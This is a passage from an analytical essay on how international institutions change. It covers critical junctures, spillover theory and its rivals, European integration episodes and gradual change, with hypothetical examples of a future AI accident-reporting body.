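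García-Montoya and Mahoney's *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* gives a more exact test, which counts an event as critical if it was both contingent, meaning that well-specified expectations would not have predicted it, and causally important. To judge importance, a researcher imagines alternative histories close to the real one. The event is necessary to the degree that the outcome disappears without it, and sufficient to the degree that the outcome still follows when other circumstances change. A critical event must score well above 50 percent on at least one of these measures and well above zero on both. The Yalta agreement was not necessary for a veto to exist, since both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted one anyway. The case is stronger that it caused the rule requiring parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement.

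These percentages are still judgements about imagined cases. Whether an event counts as contingent also depends on what a scholar expected, so two scholars with different theories may classify the same event differently. García-Montoya and Mahoney therefore advise checking a rival explanation, in which many small, ordinary causes pushed steadily in the same direction.

Newer work tries to measure directly how open institutions are to change. *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, by Callen, Levy and colleagues, treats junctures as periods of uncertainty about institutions and measures that uncertainty with an index based on 120 years of newspaper reporting. The index registers high uncertainty even when no formal change follows, so it can capture near misses that retrospective studies, as Callen and colleagues note, risk leaving out. It also signalled the First World War earlier than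 established indices of geopolitical and economic risk. Its latest readings for the United States and Britain are as high as in the early 1940s. But a high national reading does not show which institution is open to change, and uncertainty about domestic government may have no bearing on an international body for AI.

The objection is therefore much weaker against claims that an institution is open to change now. It still holds against forecasts of when the next opening will come, which option will win and how long the result will last. Critical-juncture theory does predict that if a choice is made in an open period, it will shape an institution for longer than one made in a quiet period. Evidence that governments abandon bodies founded in upheavals as quickly as those founded in ordinary times would contradict this. The prediction is weaker where enforcement is poor. Capoccia cites Steven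 Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, who argue that people do not invest in rules they expect to be ignored or overturned, so those rules stay easy to overturn.

### Signs to check while events are under way

An observer can look for the following signs without knowing the outcome. The two historical cases illustrate each one.

| Sign | UN Charter, 1944–45 | European Defence Community, 1950–54 |
|---|---|---|
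| A specific rule or body is in question. | A successor to the League | Command over future German troops |
| A government that used to block change now proposes it. | The United States, which never joined the League, hosts the drafting. | France, which opposed German rearmament, proposes German units in a common army. |
| Rival plans exist in a form that governments could adopt. | The Dumbarton Oaks text and smaller states' amendments | The treaty and German membership of NATO |
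| A few people can settle the matter and have real alternatives. | Three leaders agree the voting formula at Yalta. | French prime ministers choose whether and when to hold the vote. |
| Informed people disagree about how it will end. | The extent of the veto is in dispute until June 1945. | Four parliaments ratify while the French majority remains in doubt. |
| Leaders blame the existing arrangement as well as a culprit. | They blame the League's weakness as well as the Axis powers. | Pleven presents separate national armies as a danger alongside the Soviet threat. |
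| Supporters have the votes to ratify. | The US Senate approves by 89 to 2. | No French government is sure of a majority. |
| The pressure lasts until ratification. | The Senate votes while the war with Japan continues. | The fighting in Korea stops a year before the French vote. |

The defence treaty failed even though its founders had a draft, a group of willing governments and unusual freedom. They lacked a dependable French majority, and the fear that had united them faded before the vote. Two cases with known outcomes cannot show how often the signs are false alarms, but they suggest giving particular weight to ratification and how long it takes. Once a body exists, its budget, its recruitment and what firms spend to comply with its rules are early evidence of whether it will last.

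## Spillover: how cooperation on one task leads to cooperation on the next

Less than three years after the French National Assembly set the defence treaty aside, the same six governments signed the Rome treaties, which extended their common market from coal and steel to the whole economy. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Ernst Haas argued that membership of the Coal and Steel Community had changed how interest groups, and later governments, saw their interests. If he was right, a modest institution can create demand for a larger one without a new upheaval.

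### Haas's assumptions

Haas started from self-interest. As Niemann and Schmitter explain, he treated a state as many actors rather than one. Companies, trade unions, parties and ministries within a country want different things and can form alliances with their counterparts abroad. They also learn from experience, so a steel company that has profited from a common market may start asking for common transport rules. None of them has to believe in a united Europe. In *Neo-functionalism*, Jensen cites Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold's view that most participants want concrete economic results and see integration only as a means to them.

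Haas also assumed that politicians rarely plan far ahead. They take one decision at a time, often against a deadline and with little idea of the consequences, so a commitment that looked limited can create problems nobody expected.

Other assumptions limit where the theory applies. Haas and Lindberg thought that elites drove integration while the public tacitly accepted it. Haas seems to have assumed steady economic growth, and he expected prosperous societies to care more about wealth than about nationalism or religion. Niemann and Schmitter add that the theory assumes democratic states with developed and varied economies.

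Haas defined integration as a process in which loyalties and expectations move to a new centre, but he allowed that people could hold several loyalties at once. He later dropped loyalty from the definition and emphasised the transfer of authority and legitimacy. Authority is easier to check than loyalty, because treaties and voting rules show who may decide what.

The theory takes its name from the functionalism of David Mitrany, who expected experts to solve shared problems across borders and the people who benefited to gradually transfer their loyalty. Mitrany thought that the task should determine an organization's form and membership, and he did not confine integration to any region. Haas wrote about regions, paid more attention to elites than to popular support, and argued that interest groups and the institutions' own staff had an independent influence. In his account, a useful service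 does not lead to further integration unless somebody demands the next step and somebody negotiates it.

### Three forms of spillover

Later scholars divided spillover into three forms according to where the pressure comes from. One form, functional spillover, comes from links between tasks. Jensen's example begins with governments that agree to let workers move freely between their countries. A nurse who trained in one country still cannot work in another, because the two have different rules on qualifications. Free movement will not work for nurses until governments also cooperate on professional education, so they take up a subject they had not meant to address. They could instead refuse and accept that free movement excludes nurses.

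Political spillover starts when national elites decide that they can no longer solve an important problem at home. In the 1980s the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, pressed for a single European market because one set of rules would suit their companies better than twelve. Lindberg focused more on government officials. Thousands met regularly in the Community's committees, and he expected them to get used to looking for joint solutions. Governments then agree to extend cooperation because their own officials, or groups they depend on, ask for it.

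Cultivated spillover comes from supranational officials. Haas thought that governments negotiating alone tend to settle for whatever the least willing member will accept. A mediator such as the European Commission, the Community's executive, can instead link several issues so that each government gains something in return for its concession. If one government wants to protect farm spending and another wants help for industry, the Commission can put both into a package. Governments can also strike such deals on their own, so a package is evidence of cultivated spillover only if the officials made a difference to it.

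### From coal and steel to transport rates

Removing customs duties on coal would have achieved little if railways had gone on charging more to carry it across a border. *La politique des transports de la Communauté européenne du charbon* (French Ministère des Travaux publics et des Transports, 1963) reports that transport made up as much as half the delivered price for some buyers. Coal, steel, ore and scrap accounted for about 40 percent of all transport in the Community.

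The founders anticipated this link. Article 70 of the 1951 treaty banned transport rates that discriminated by country of origin or destination, and required that rates be published or reported to the High Authority. It left the rest of transport policy to the member states. A government that disliked these rules could have refused to sign the treaty.

The next step concerned how railways calculated their charges. A railway charged a fixed terminal fee plus a rate per kilometre that fell with distance. When a load went from Pont-à-Mousson in France to Essen in Germany, the German railway charged a second terminal fee at the border and started counting the distance from zero again. The effect was much like a customs duty. A committee of experts considered a uniform scale of charges for all coal and steel traffic, but dropped the idea because the treaty left rate policy to the states and some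 railways might have lost a lot of money.

In March 1955 the governments agreed on a more modest scheme that phased out the second fee and counted the whole distance, while each country kept its own scale. They had limited room to refuse, because the treaty allowed the High Authority to set a date for these international rates to take effect on their own if the governments failed to agree on wider harmonisation of transport prices within two and a half years. Traffic grew so much that the railways' total revenue rose, and the scheme later covered transit through Switzerland and Austria, which were outside the Community.

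The treaty's competition rules, which banned subsidies, also applied to transport rates, since a special railway discount for one mine has much the same effect as a subsidy. In February 1958 the High Authority ruled on a number of French and German discounts. The two governments accepted some of its decisions and challenged others in the Community's Court of Justice, which mostly sided with the High Authority and allowed such support only for exceptional, temporary difficulties that companies could not have foreseen. Governments still resisted, and the delays they obtained, along with a growing number of secret rates, greatly weakened the rulings.

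Railways gave other discounts to compete with barges and lorries. The High Authority generally allowed these, but it could not judge whether they were justified, because barge and lorry operators did not publish their prices. Supervising the railways properly therefore required information about road and river transport. Haas described this kind of pressure, but in this case several governments refused to yield to it.

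In 1957 the governments agreed to bring regulated domestic freight rates on the Rhine into line with the unregulated international ones. They never applied the agreement, and in 1960 the West German government declared it unworkable. That November the Council of Ministers rejected a plan merely to register international freight rates on the waterways west of the Rhine.

The dispute over road transport went to court twice. According to Commercial Motor's *Publication of rates the background*, the Dutch government offered in 1958 to report confidentially the prices hauliers had charged, but not to give rates in advance. The High Authority ordered publication in 1959. Italy and the Netherlands sued, and the Court annulled the order because Article 70 gave the High Authority no power to issue it. In 1961 the High Authority tried again with a recommendation, which bound governments to the aim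 but let them choose the means. The Dutch sued again, lost in July 1962 and put a bill before their parliament. Commercial Motor's *Published Rates for European Coal and Steel* pointed out that Britain would probably have to publish its rates too if it joined.

The ministry concluded that governments cooperated on measures specific to coal and steel but resisted those that affected their transport systems as a whole. Most of what the High Authority achieved also rested on duties in the original treaty. The chain is therefore better evidence that linked tasks create pressure than it is evidence that this pressure leads to new powers. The Rome Treaty provided for a common transport policy and for competition rules across the economy, but governments signed it in 1957, before the court cases over publication, and each of them could have refused it too.

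### Outcomes other than spillover

Haas at first believed that spillover would be more or less automatic. His former student Philippe Schmitter had studied two Latin American schemes that later failed, and set out a wider range of outcomes. *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter, 2002) restates the theory he first published around 1970. The theory tracks whether members change an organization's scope, its authority or both. *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s* (Stumpf, 2010) summarises the original version as seven strategies. The examples in the table are invented and concern a body that collects reports of AI accidents.

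| Outcome | Scope | Authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Grows | Grows | The body also starts testing models, and members must act on its results. |
| Spill-around | Grows | Stays about the same | Members set up a separate body for testing, in which each keeps a veto. |
| Build-up | Stays about the same | Grows | Members make accident reports compulsory. |
| Retrenchment | Shrinks | Grows | The body drops minor accidents but can demand evidence about serious ones. |
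| Muddle-about | Grows | Shrinks | The body debates more subjects but loses its right to request documents. |
| Spillback | Shrinks | Shrinks | Members stop reporting some accidents and make the remaining reports voluntary. |
| Encapsulation | Stays about the same | Stays about the same | The body goes on collecting the same reports. |

Schmitter considered encapsulation the normal outcome. The organization provides a useful service, its clients do not want to risk losing that service, and its small staff would rather keep to established procedures. He expected spillover to become the most likely outcome only after an organization has survived its early crises and begun to affect its members' domestic politics, and most never get that far. This forecast is much less encouraging than Haas's original one for anyone hoping that a small AI body will grow.

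Success can also stop an organization from growing. Schmitter expected members who were satisfied with their share of the benefits to leave things as they were. Moderately dissatisfied members would give the organization new tasks or more power to redistribute the gains, and very dissatisfied ones would pull back.

In this version of the theory, change comes in bursts. Governments reconsider an organization when it performs worse than they expected, distributes benefits in a way some of them won't accept, or causes side effects they can no longer ignore. Outside shocks can also prompt this. This brings neofunctionalism closer to the critical-juncture account, but the two differ on the role of prior cooperation. Schmitter argued that, under the right conditions, prior cooperation makes governments more likely to resolve a crisis by expanding the organization than by leaving it unchanged or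 abandoning it.

### Niemann's conditions and opposing forces

Arne Niemann's revision, which he and Schmitter describe together, tries to specify those conditions. Decision-makers must first find the link between two tasks compelling. They are more likely to do so if the original goal matters greatly to them and depends heavily on the next step. They may believe in the link more strongly than the facts justify. European governments, for example, acted on the belief that removing border checks between their countries required common policies on visas and asylum. Borders had always been fairly easy to cross, so removing the checks arguably made less difference than the governments thought.

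Governments that foresee spillover may refuse the first step. In the negotiations that led to the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, some governments saw advantages in letting the Community handle trade in services with the rest of the world. But they feared that the Commission would use this power to regulate services inside the Community, which contributed to their refusal. A government that suspects a small AI body is meant to grow could react the same way, unless the immediate benefit outweighs its worry about what comes later.

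Spillover also depends on the number of existing common tasks. *n* subjects have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, so four subjects have six and eight have 28. A body with a single task has few links to exploit, although this count doesn't measure how strong each link is.

Political spillover is more likely when interest groups can expect large gains, see them easily and have had time to learn how the common institutions work. In the services negotiations, complicated trade rules made the benefits hard to see, and businesses gave little support. Officials who meet regularly also need time to develop common habits, and may not develop them if they distrust one another or their subject becomes politically controversial. Cultivated spillover depends on a secretariat that is united, has allies among interest groups and powerful states, and knows how far it can push governments.

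Niemann also included forces that can stall or reverse integration. One is sovereignty-consciousness, the reluctance to hand national powers to a common body, which often draws on national traditions and identity. Another is domestic constraint, such as pressure from a coalition partner or a legal system that would be hard to adapt. West Germany raised objections of this second kind to the Rhine agreement when it argued that free rates on the river would disrupt its system for coordinating transport.

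The many conditions make the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a supporter can explain almost any failure afterwards by pointing to a missing condition. To avoid this, researchers would have to assess the conditions before they know the outcome.

### Telling spillover from a fresh bargain

Liberal intergovernmentalism, the main rival theory, holds that integration results from bargains between governments pursuing domestic, mainly economic, interests. Its best-known proponent is Andrew Moravcsik. Both theories expect governments to sign the agreement, so the fact that they signed is not evidence for one theory over the other. Schmitter argues that the two would be almost indistinguishable if Moravcsik accepted that companies and movements organized across borders also influence what governments want. To distinguish them, we need evidence of whether earlier cooperation changed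 what governments wanted. An expansion should pass the following checks before it counts as spillover.

1. It goes beyond what the founders had already agreed. The ban on discriminatory transport rates fails this check because it was in the 1951 treaty.
2. The existing task had run into a definite problem before the organization's role grew. Schmitter accepts that growth without a prior rise in tension would not fit his theory.
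3. Decision-makers believed at the time that they needed the new step to solve the problem. Internal papers are better evidence of this than speeches, in which officials may use the argument to win support.
4. Companies, ministries or other groups changed their demands after dealing with the existing body. If they had wanted the same thing beforehand, a bargain based on their old interests explains the result just as well.
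5. If the claim is that officials cultivated the expansion, they proposed the link or brokered the package, and governments changed their positions afterwards.
6. An outside shock would not have produced the same agreement without the existing body. Niemann counts some outside pressures as "exogenous spillover", but if every response to a shock qualifies, the theory can hardly be wrong.
7. The body's scope or authority increased in practice. The Rhine agreement of 1957 would have passed on paper, but governments never applied it.

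The third and fourth checks are the most useful for distinguishing the two theories but also the hardest, because they require a record of what people wanted before the first body existed. Researchers also need to look at problems that led to no expansion. Schmitter says the theory's basic assumption is false if an organization's shortcomings cause serious tension and its members neither compensate for them nor look for alternatives.

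## What the history of European integration shows about spillover and crises

Members of the European Community have seldom left a serious problem alone, so Schmitter's condition for rejecting neofunctionalism has rarely been met. A better test is what governments did about each problem and whether an upheaval was needed to make them act. The table shows what to expect under each theory in five episodes. These expectations are inferred with hindsight, because neither school published such forecasts at the time.

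| Episode | Spillover account | Critical-juncture account |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Chair crisis, 1965–66 | The Commission finds a package that satisfies every government and increases the Community's authority. | The outcome is open during the crisis, and the rule that ends it lasts. |
| Single European Act, 1986–87 | Companies and officials whom the national veto frustrates persuade governments to loosen it. | The veto stays until an upheaval dislodges it. |
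| Monetary union, 1988–92 | A single market makes separate currencies harder to manage, so governments merge them. | Governments give up their currencies only when an upheaval changes what is possible. |
| Euro crisis and banking union, 2010–14 | The gaps in monetary union cause problems, and governments fill them. | The danger of collapse makes governments accept what they had long refused. |
| Pandemic borrowing, 2020 | An uneven recovery threatens the single market, so governments add common funds. | The shock ends old objections to common debt, and the new practice lasts. |

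### The Empty Chair crisis and Haas's retraction

In 1965 the six members had a common farm policy but no lasting way to pay for it. France wanted one because it had large surpluses to sell. The Commission proposed a package that would finance the farm policy but also give the Community its own revenue from customs duties and farm levies, and give the European Parliament more say over the budget. The package was a very clear attempt at the cultivated spillover Haas described. President Charles de Gaulle wanted the farm finance but not the rest of the package, and he also wanted to stop the extension of majority voting due in January 1966. When the talks missed their deadline on 30 June 1965, he kept French ministers away from the Council for seven months.

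The package failed, and the crisis ended in the Luxembourg Compromise. The critical-juncture account fits this outcome, since the informal veto constrained the Council until the Single European Act, about 37 times as long as the boycott had lasted. But earlier cooperation limited the damage. The main French farmers' union opposed de Gaulle in the presidential election that December, and he needed a second round to win. *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (Haas, 1976) also points out that the French threat was conditional. France withdrew it after the others had made concessions and it had reduced its own demands.

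Stanley Hoffmann, in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), saw the boycott as a sign that the nation-state was still strong. He became known for separating low politics, which covers economic welfare, from high politics, which covers diplomacy, defence and a country's standing in the world. In low politics, a government can accept a loss on steel tariffs in return for a gain on grain prices. No comparable gain would make up for losing control of its army, so it prefers to rely on itself in high politics, and spillover should stop there.

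Hoffmann's distinction, like the federalists' complaint about Monnet, fits defence better than currency. Subjects can also move from one category to the other, as in 1965, when a dispute over farm finance became a dispute over who had the final say. The distinction explains nothing if a subject counts as high politics whenever governments refuse to share control of it, so anyone using it to make predictions has to classify the subjects in advance.

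In the 1970s Haas gave up on his own theory. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, put this down mainly to de Gaulle. Haas gave a broader reason in his own article, where he wrote that theories of regional integration were "becoming obsolescent" because most governments no longer behaved as the theories assumed. The theories made three assumptions: that integration would end in a definable set of institutions, that members would favour their partners over outsiders when the two conflicted, and that governments would decide in small, separate steps. Since 1968, governments had faced problems that a customs union did little to solve, and they were trying to deal with several linked problems at once without much of a plan. Haas still thought that in earlier years governments had behaved as the theory assumed.

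He later changed his mind again, calling the revised tradition "no longer obsolescent" in his introduction to the 2004 edition of *The Uniting of Europe* (quoted in Niemann and Schmitter). Integration had sped up again by then, which is a reason for some caution about this judgement. Moravcsik (2005) complains in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* that scholars criticised neofunctionalism whenever integration stagnated and rediscovered it whenever integration progressed.

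### The Single European Act as a change without an upheaval

Building a common market was slow because any minister could veto a common product standard. The Court of Justice opened another route in 1979, when it ruled that West Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol. This ruling led to the principle of mutual recognition, under which a product lawfully sold in one member state can generally be sold in all of them. *European Integration and the Legal System* (Stone Sweet, 2005) describes how the Commission and business coalitions then persuaded governments to base a general plan for the single market on mutual recognition. The Single European Act let the Council pass most of the necessary laws by qualified majority, a weighted vote that no single member can block.

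Of the five episodes, this one best supports neofunctionalism. The existing task had run into a specific problem, companies and officials pressed for a solution, and the Community's authority grew. It is also the hardest to explain with the critical-juncture account, because governments loosened an entrenched veto without a war or a financial collapse. A defender of that account could point to March 1983, when President François Mitterrand had to choose within days between keeping the franc in the European Monetary System, which limited exchange-rate movements, and pursuing a more independent economic policy. He kept the franc in, and France became more open to a single market. That was a contingent choice by very few people, but it took place in one country, and an existing European commitment helped to set its terms.

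### Moravcsik's case for state bargains

Moravcsik explains the same events without spillover. In his account, changes in the world economy alter what domestic producers want, and governments take up their demands. Governments then bargain with each other, and those with more bargaining power get more of what they want. The governments delegate powers to common institutions so that each can trust the others to keep the bargain. He attributes the single market to growing foreign investment and conflicting national regulations in the 1980s.

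Haas regarded the Treaty of Rome as spillover from coal and steel, but Moravcsik argues that the demand for a common market came from a shift in world trade after the war. Industrial countries increasingly traded manufactured goods with one another rather than for raw materials from poorer countries, and most of this shift happened well before the Community had finished cutting its tariffs. Monnet wanted to continue sector by sector, with nuclear energy and transport next. He opposed the common market so strongly that he repeatedly asked the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, and other leading politicians to block it. The common market succeeded anyway, and his sectoral plans achieved little.

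Governments' positions also changed less than Haas would have expected. Over four decades, Germany and Britain favoured free trade in industrial goods more than France did. France wanted subsidised markets for its farm surpluses, Germany wanted high farm prices, and Britain opposed a common farm policy. Even the policy's notorious surpluses were no surprise, because experts had recommended lower subsidies, which politicians rejected as too unpopular.

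Moravcsik also finds that the Commission rarely made a decisive difference. An official can steer a negotiation only by knowing or doing something that governments can't find out or do themselves, and governments have large staffs and strong reasons to negotiate well. He counts parts of the single market programme under Jacques Delors, the Commission's president from 1985, as almost the only proven exception.

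The argument from stable positions is incomplete, because Moravcsik mostly shows that governments kept their *relative* positions. France could have remained more protectionist than Germany even if all the governments had come to want much more integration. Niemann and Schmitter object that intergovernmentalists study treaty negotiations as isolated events and overlook how the process between negotiations changes the participants. Moravcsik accepts that research on the Court of Justice has consistently supported neofunctionalism, but warns against generalising from the Court to the whole Community.

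### Testing the link between trade and law

The best-known quantitative test also concerns the Court. In *Constructing a Supranational Constitution*, Stone Sweet and Brunell (1998) examined whether trade between members, lawsuits and European rules reinforced one another. For example, an importer whose goods are kept out by a national rule might sue in a national court, which refers the question of European law to the Court of Justice. If the Court strikes down the rule, trade grows, and more importers run into other obstacles. New European laws also give people new grounds on which to sue.

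Stone Sweet's later summary covers the wider project, with data for 1959 to 1998. The researchers measured trade within the Community, the questions that national courts referred to the Court of Justice, the laws that the Community adopted and the founding of almost 600 lobby groups. They sorted the referrals, laws and lobby groups into 16 policy areas so they could compare areas as well as years. They then used econometric methods to test the links between these measures.

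Stone Sweet reports that trade was the main cause of litigation over European law, and that the growth of the legal system in turn increased trade. Over time, trade had less effect on litigation and European rules had more. Stone Sweet and Brunell concluded that governments "react to but do not control" the activity that generally drives integration.

Series that all rise over several decades can easily look connected when they are not. The comparison across policy areas makes a false connection less likely here. So does a later test by two economists, Pitarakis and Tridimas, who found that the Community's legal order increased trade among members as a share of economic activity. They did not regard this as support for neofunctionalism, but Stone Sweet replies that he and Brunell had derived the same prediction from their version of the theory.

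The relationships changed around 1970 and again after 1985. Free-trade rules that governments had written into the Treaty of Rome came into force in January 1970, and governments agreed the Single European Act in the mid-1980s. Lawsuits and trade therefore seem to have advanced integration between the major bargains, but its pace also depended on what those bargains contained. Community legislation kept growing in the 1970s even though governments could veto it, but many of the more ambitious projects stalled.

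### The single currency

Monetary union has a strong functional logic. If a country fixes its exchange rate and lets capital move freely, it cannot also choose its own interest rate. If it sets a lower rate than its neighbours, investors move their money abroad until it raises the rate or abandons the fixed exchange rate. In 1988 the members agreed to remove the remaining controls on capital as part of the single market. Most of them were also holding their currencies steady against the German mark, so in practice they had to follow the German central bank's interest rates. A common central bank would at least give them a vote on the interest rates they had to follow.

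A committee under Delors published a plan for monetary union in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, so the pressure for it predated the upheaval. But governments had rejected a common currency several times as too great an intrusion on their sovereignty. German reunification changed this, because neighbouring countries wanted to tie a larger Germany to the Community. Ruggie and colleagues agree that reunification did much to secure the Maastricht Treaty, but still see the outcome as support for Haas, since governments responded to an old security problem by integrating further.

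That interpretation comes close to counting every response to a shock as spillover. Each theory explains a different part of the result. Without the single market and the Delors plan, nobody would have had a common currency ready as an answer to reunification, and the plan might have waited much longer if reunification had not happened. Moravcsik would add that capital flows were growing worldwide. That is true, but the members had made those flows harder to resist by agreeing to remove their capital controls.

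Ruggie and colleagues did not expect monetary union to cause much more spillover, because its founders had insulated the European Central Bank from the Commission and from organised interests, and the Union was already active in almost every policy area. But within a few years the currency had caused more spillover than they expected.

### The euro crisis and "failing forward"

The Maastricht Treaty created a common currency but left governments to supervise and rescue their own banks. Banks lent heavily to their own governments. In a crisis each could weaken the other, because a government that rescued its banks took on more debt, and doubts about that debt reduced the value of the bonds its banks held. Ireland got into trouble this way after 2008. A euro member could not respond by devaluing its currency or ordering its central bank to print money.

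In 2010, euro members lent money to Greece and set up a temporary rescue fund, which they later replaced with a permanent one. In June 2012, with Spanish banks in trouble, leaders agreed on a common bank supervisor. The European Central Bank began directly supervising about 120 of the largest banks in November 2014, and a common authority and fund for winding up failing banks followed. These steps make up most of the banking union, but it still had no common deposit insurance a decade after the Commission proposed it in 2015.

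Spillover explains very well why banking was integrated next, since that was where monetary union had a gap, but it explains the timing less well. Economists had pointed out the gap for years, but governments acted only when investors began to doubt that the euro would survive. Schmidt (2024) says in *Theorising European integration* that German opposition delayed any decision on Greece until that point.

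Scholars still disagree about who controlled the response to the euro crisis. Liberal intergovernmentalists describe a game of chicken in which every government wanted to save the euro and the stronger ones pushed most of the cost onto the weaker. Others emphasise the Commission's work on new rules and the central bank's role in promoting the banking union. Schmidt argues that bargaining power explains why German preferences won at first, but not why Germany repeatedly agreed to measures it had initially resisted. She also cites a rival explanation for these concessions, that Germany was trading them for gains elsewhere.

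In 2016 Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier proposed "failing forward" to explain the whole sequence. Governments with different preferences agree on the little that all of them can accept, so the institution they create is incomplete. The missing parts eventually cause a crisis, which pushes governments to agree on another step. They bargain the same way as before, so they do just enough to end the emergency. The new arrangement is incomplete too, and can cause the next crisis.

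Jones and his co-authors built this argument by combining liberal intergovernmentalism, which explains why each bargain is incomplete, with neofunctionalism, which explains how the gaps create pressure for further integration. The argument also connects spillover with critical junctures. Haas expected functional pressure to produce fairly steady growth, but under failing forward the pressure builds until it causes a crisis, which is when governments make their main decisions. Critical-juncture accounts often begin with an outside shock, whereas here the earlier institution helps to cause the crisis, and its gaps suggest what governments should add.

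The argument gives no way to predict when a failure will lead to further integration. In July 2015 the German finance ministry proposed that Greece might leave the euro for at least five years, and if Greece had left, the same incomplete bargain would have led to a retreat. The asylum rules were also incomplete. They made the country of first arrival responsible for most claims, with no reliable way to share the burden. When more than a million people arrived in 2015, ministers voted to relocate 120,000 of them, Hungary refused to take part, and governments did not adopt a broad reform until 2024. Inaction was more dangerous for the euro's members than for governments in the asylum dispute, because the collapse of the currency would have hurt all of them.

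### Joint borrowing in the pandemic

The pandemic of 2020 hit an incomplete economic union, though incomplete integration had not caused the crisis. Richer states could afford far more aid to their companies than Italy or Spain. An uneven recovery threatened fair competition in the single market and could have reopened the debt crisis. In March, nine governments called for common debt, which Germany and the Netherlands had opposed throughout the euro crisis. In May, Germany changed its position and joined France in proposing a fund for grants. In July, all 27 leaders agreed that the Commission would borrow €750 billion (in 2018 prices), €390 billion of it for grants and the rest for loans.

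The critical-juncture account explains how quickly leaders acted here. Four months after the nine governments' appeal, they had accepted common borrowing on a scale that years of argument had not achieved. Existing institutions influenced how they used the opportunity. The Commission could borrow against the Union's budget, and Schmidt describes how it turned its existing ideas on climate, digital technology and inequality into goals for the fund. But the fund's founders tried to prevent path dependence by describing the borrowing as a one-off, ending new net borrowing in 2026 and requiring repayment by 2058.

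Governments have nevertheless returned to common borrowing. In May 2025, they approved up to €150 billion of it for loans to members that buy weapons, and in December 2025 leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine. This fits a critical juncture with lasting effects, because governments are reusing a method they had resisted for a decade. It is weaker evidence for spillover, because Russia's war and doubts about American protection created the need. Each round of borrowing also still requires a separate decision.

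### Voters as an obstacle

Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in 2009 that the public no longer gave integration the tacit acceptance that Haas and Lindberg had assumed. In their theory, postfunctionalism, common problems still create a demand for European solutions, but those solutions can conflict with people's attachment to their nation and their wish to govern themselves. Once parties compete over these issues, governments have less room to compromise. Hooghe and Marks called this a "constraining dissensus" and expected it to reduce both the level and the scope of integration. Schmitter, by contrast, had predicted in 1969 that political controversy would lead to more integration.

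Several referendums support Hooghe and Marks. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992, before accepting it with exemptions the next year, and French voters approved it with only 51 percent of the vote. Referendum defeats in 2005 ended the Constitutional Treaty, and in 2016 British voters chose to leave the Union. A theory that considers only officials and interest groups would not have predicted the British result.

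Yet governments created the banking union and the pandemic fund after politics had become more hostile. They largely avoided referendums, relying on ordinary legislation, the central bank's existing powers and agreements between governments. Public opposition therefore seems mainly to affect how governments integrate and what they design, without ruling out every step. Schmidt raises two objections to the theory: controversy arises only when politicians take an issue up, and some governments cope with it much better than others. Under some conditions, controversy may even strengthen the case for common action.

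Schmidt favours none of the rival theories and describes a field that is only beginning to combine them. She gives failing forward as one attempt to show how governments and European institutions affect each other. The five episodes also support combining the theories, in varying proportions. Neofunctionalism alone explains much of the Single European Act, but the banking union and the pandemic fund also needed an emergency. The loan to Ukraine shows how governments now work around domestic opposition. Leaders secured agreement by promising Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic that they would bear none of the cost.

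## How existing bodies gain new functions: layering, conversion and drift

Many historical institutionalists now doubt that large change happens only at critical junctures, because the field has found so many cases of people working around an obstacle, as European leaders did with the loan for Ukraine.

Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* opens with the British House of Lords, a chamber of hereditary landowners. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the chamber but never did. A Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members around 2000. The chamber has since become a significant defender of civil liberties. The 1911 reform followed a constitutional crisis, but the later ones came in fairly ordinary times.

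Mahoney and Thelen object that theories of path dependence explain well why institutions stay the same, but need an outside shock to explain why they change. They look for causes of change inside the institution. Rules give some people more money and influence than others, so the losers keep looking for ways round them and the winners have to keep defending them. The people who write a rule also cannot foresee every case, and others usually apply it. In 1964, for example, a compromise in the US Congress left the new commission for enforcing equal employment rights very weak. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts read the law broadly, which produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Capoccia, who helped to develop the theory of critical junctures, describes theories of gradual change from within as highly influential.

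### Four modes of change and a table to predict them

Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Beyond Continuity*, classified the ways in which institutions change gradually. Mahoney and Thelen use four modes:

- Displacement removes old rules and puts new ones in their place, either at once or as people slowly defect to a competing set.
- Layering keeps the old rules and adds new ones on top or alongside. European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary private ones.
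- Conversion keeps the text but turns it to a new purpose. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and politicians have used that line to support labour rights and civil rights.
- Drift also keeps the text, but circumstances change and nobody updates it. Japan's Liberal Democrats stayed in power partly by not moving parliamentary seats to the growing cities.

Mahoney and Thelen predict which mode will occur by asking whether defenders of the existing arrangement can block change and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing its rules.

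| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong vetoes** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak vetoes** | Displacement | Conversion |

If vetoes are strong and the rule is precise, reformers can neither repeal nor reinterpret it, but they can often add a new rule beside it, because people who can protect the old rule may not be able to block the new one. If vetoes are strong and the rule is loose, drift is more likely. Veto holders can stop others from openly putting the rule to a new use, but they may be unable or unwilling to do the work of keeping it effective. If vetoes are weak and the rule is precise, opponents can replace it. If vetoes are weak and the rule is loose, using the existing rule differently is easier than fighting for a new one.

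The drift cell is the least convincing. Japan's allocation of seats was precise, yet it drifted because the governing party refused to revise it. Precise rules can therefore drift too, perhaps faster than vague ones, because officials have less room to adapt them.

### Layering: nuclear inspections after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to making them. Under the standard agreement of the early 1970s, its inspectors mainly verified material the state had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with a mandate from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the Agency's ordinary inspectors had visited regularly.

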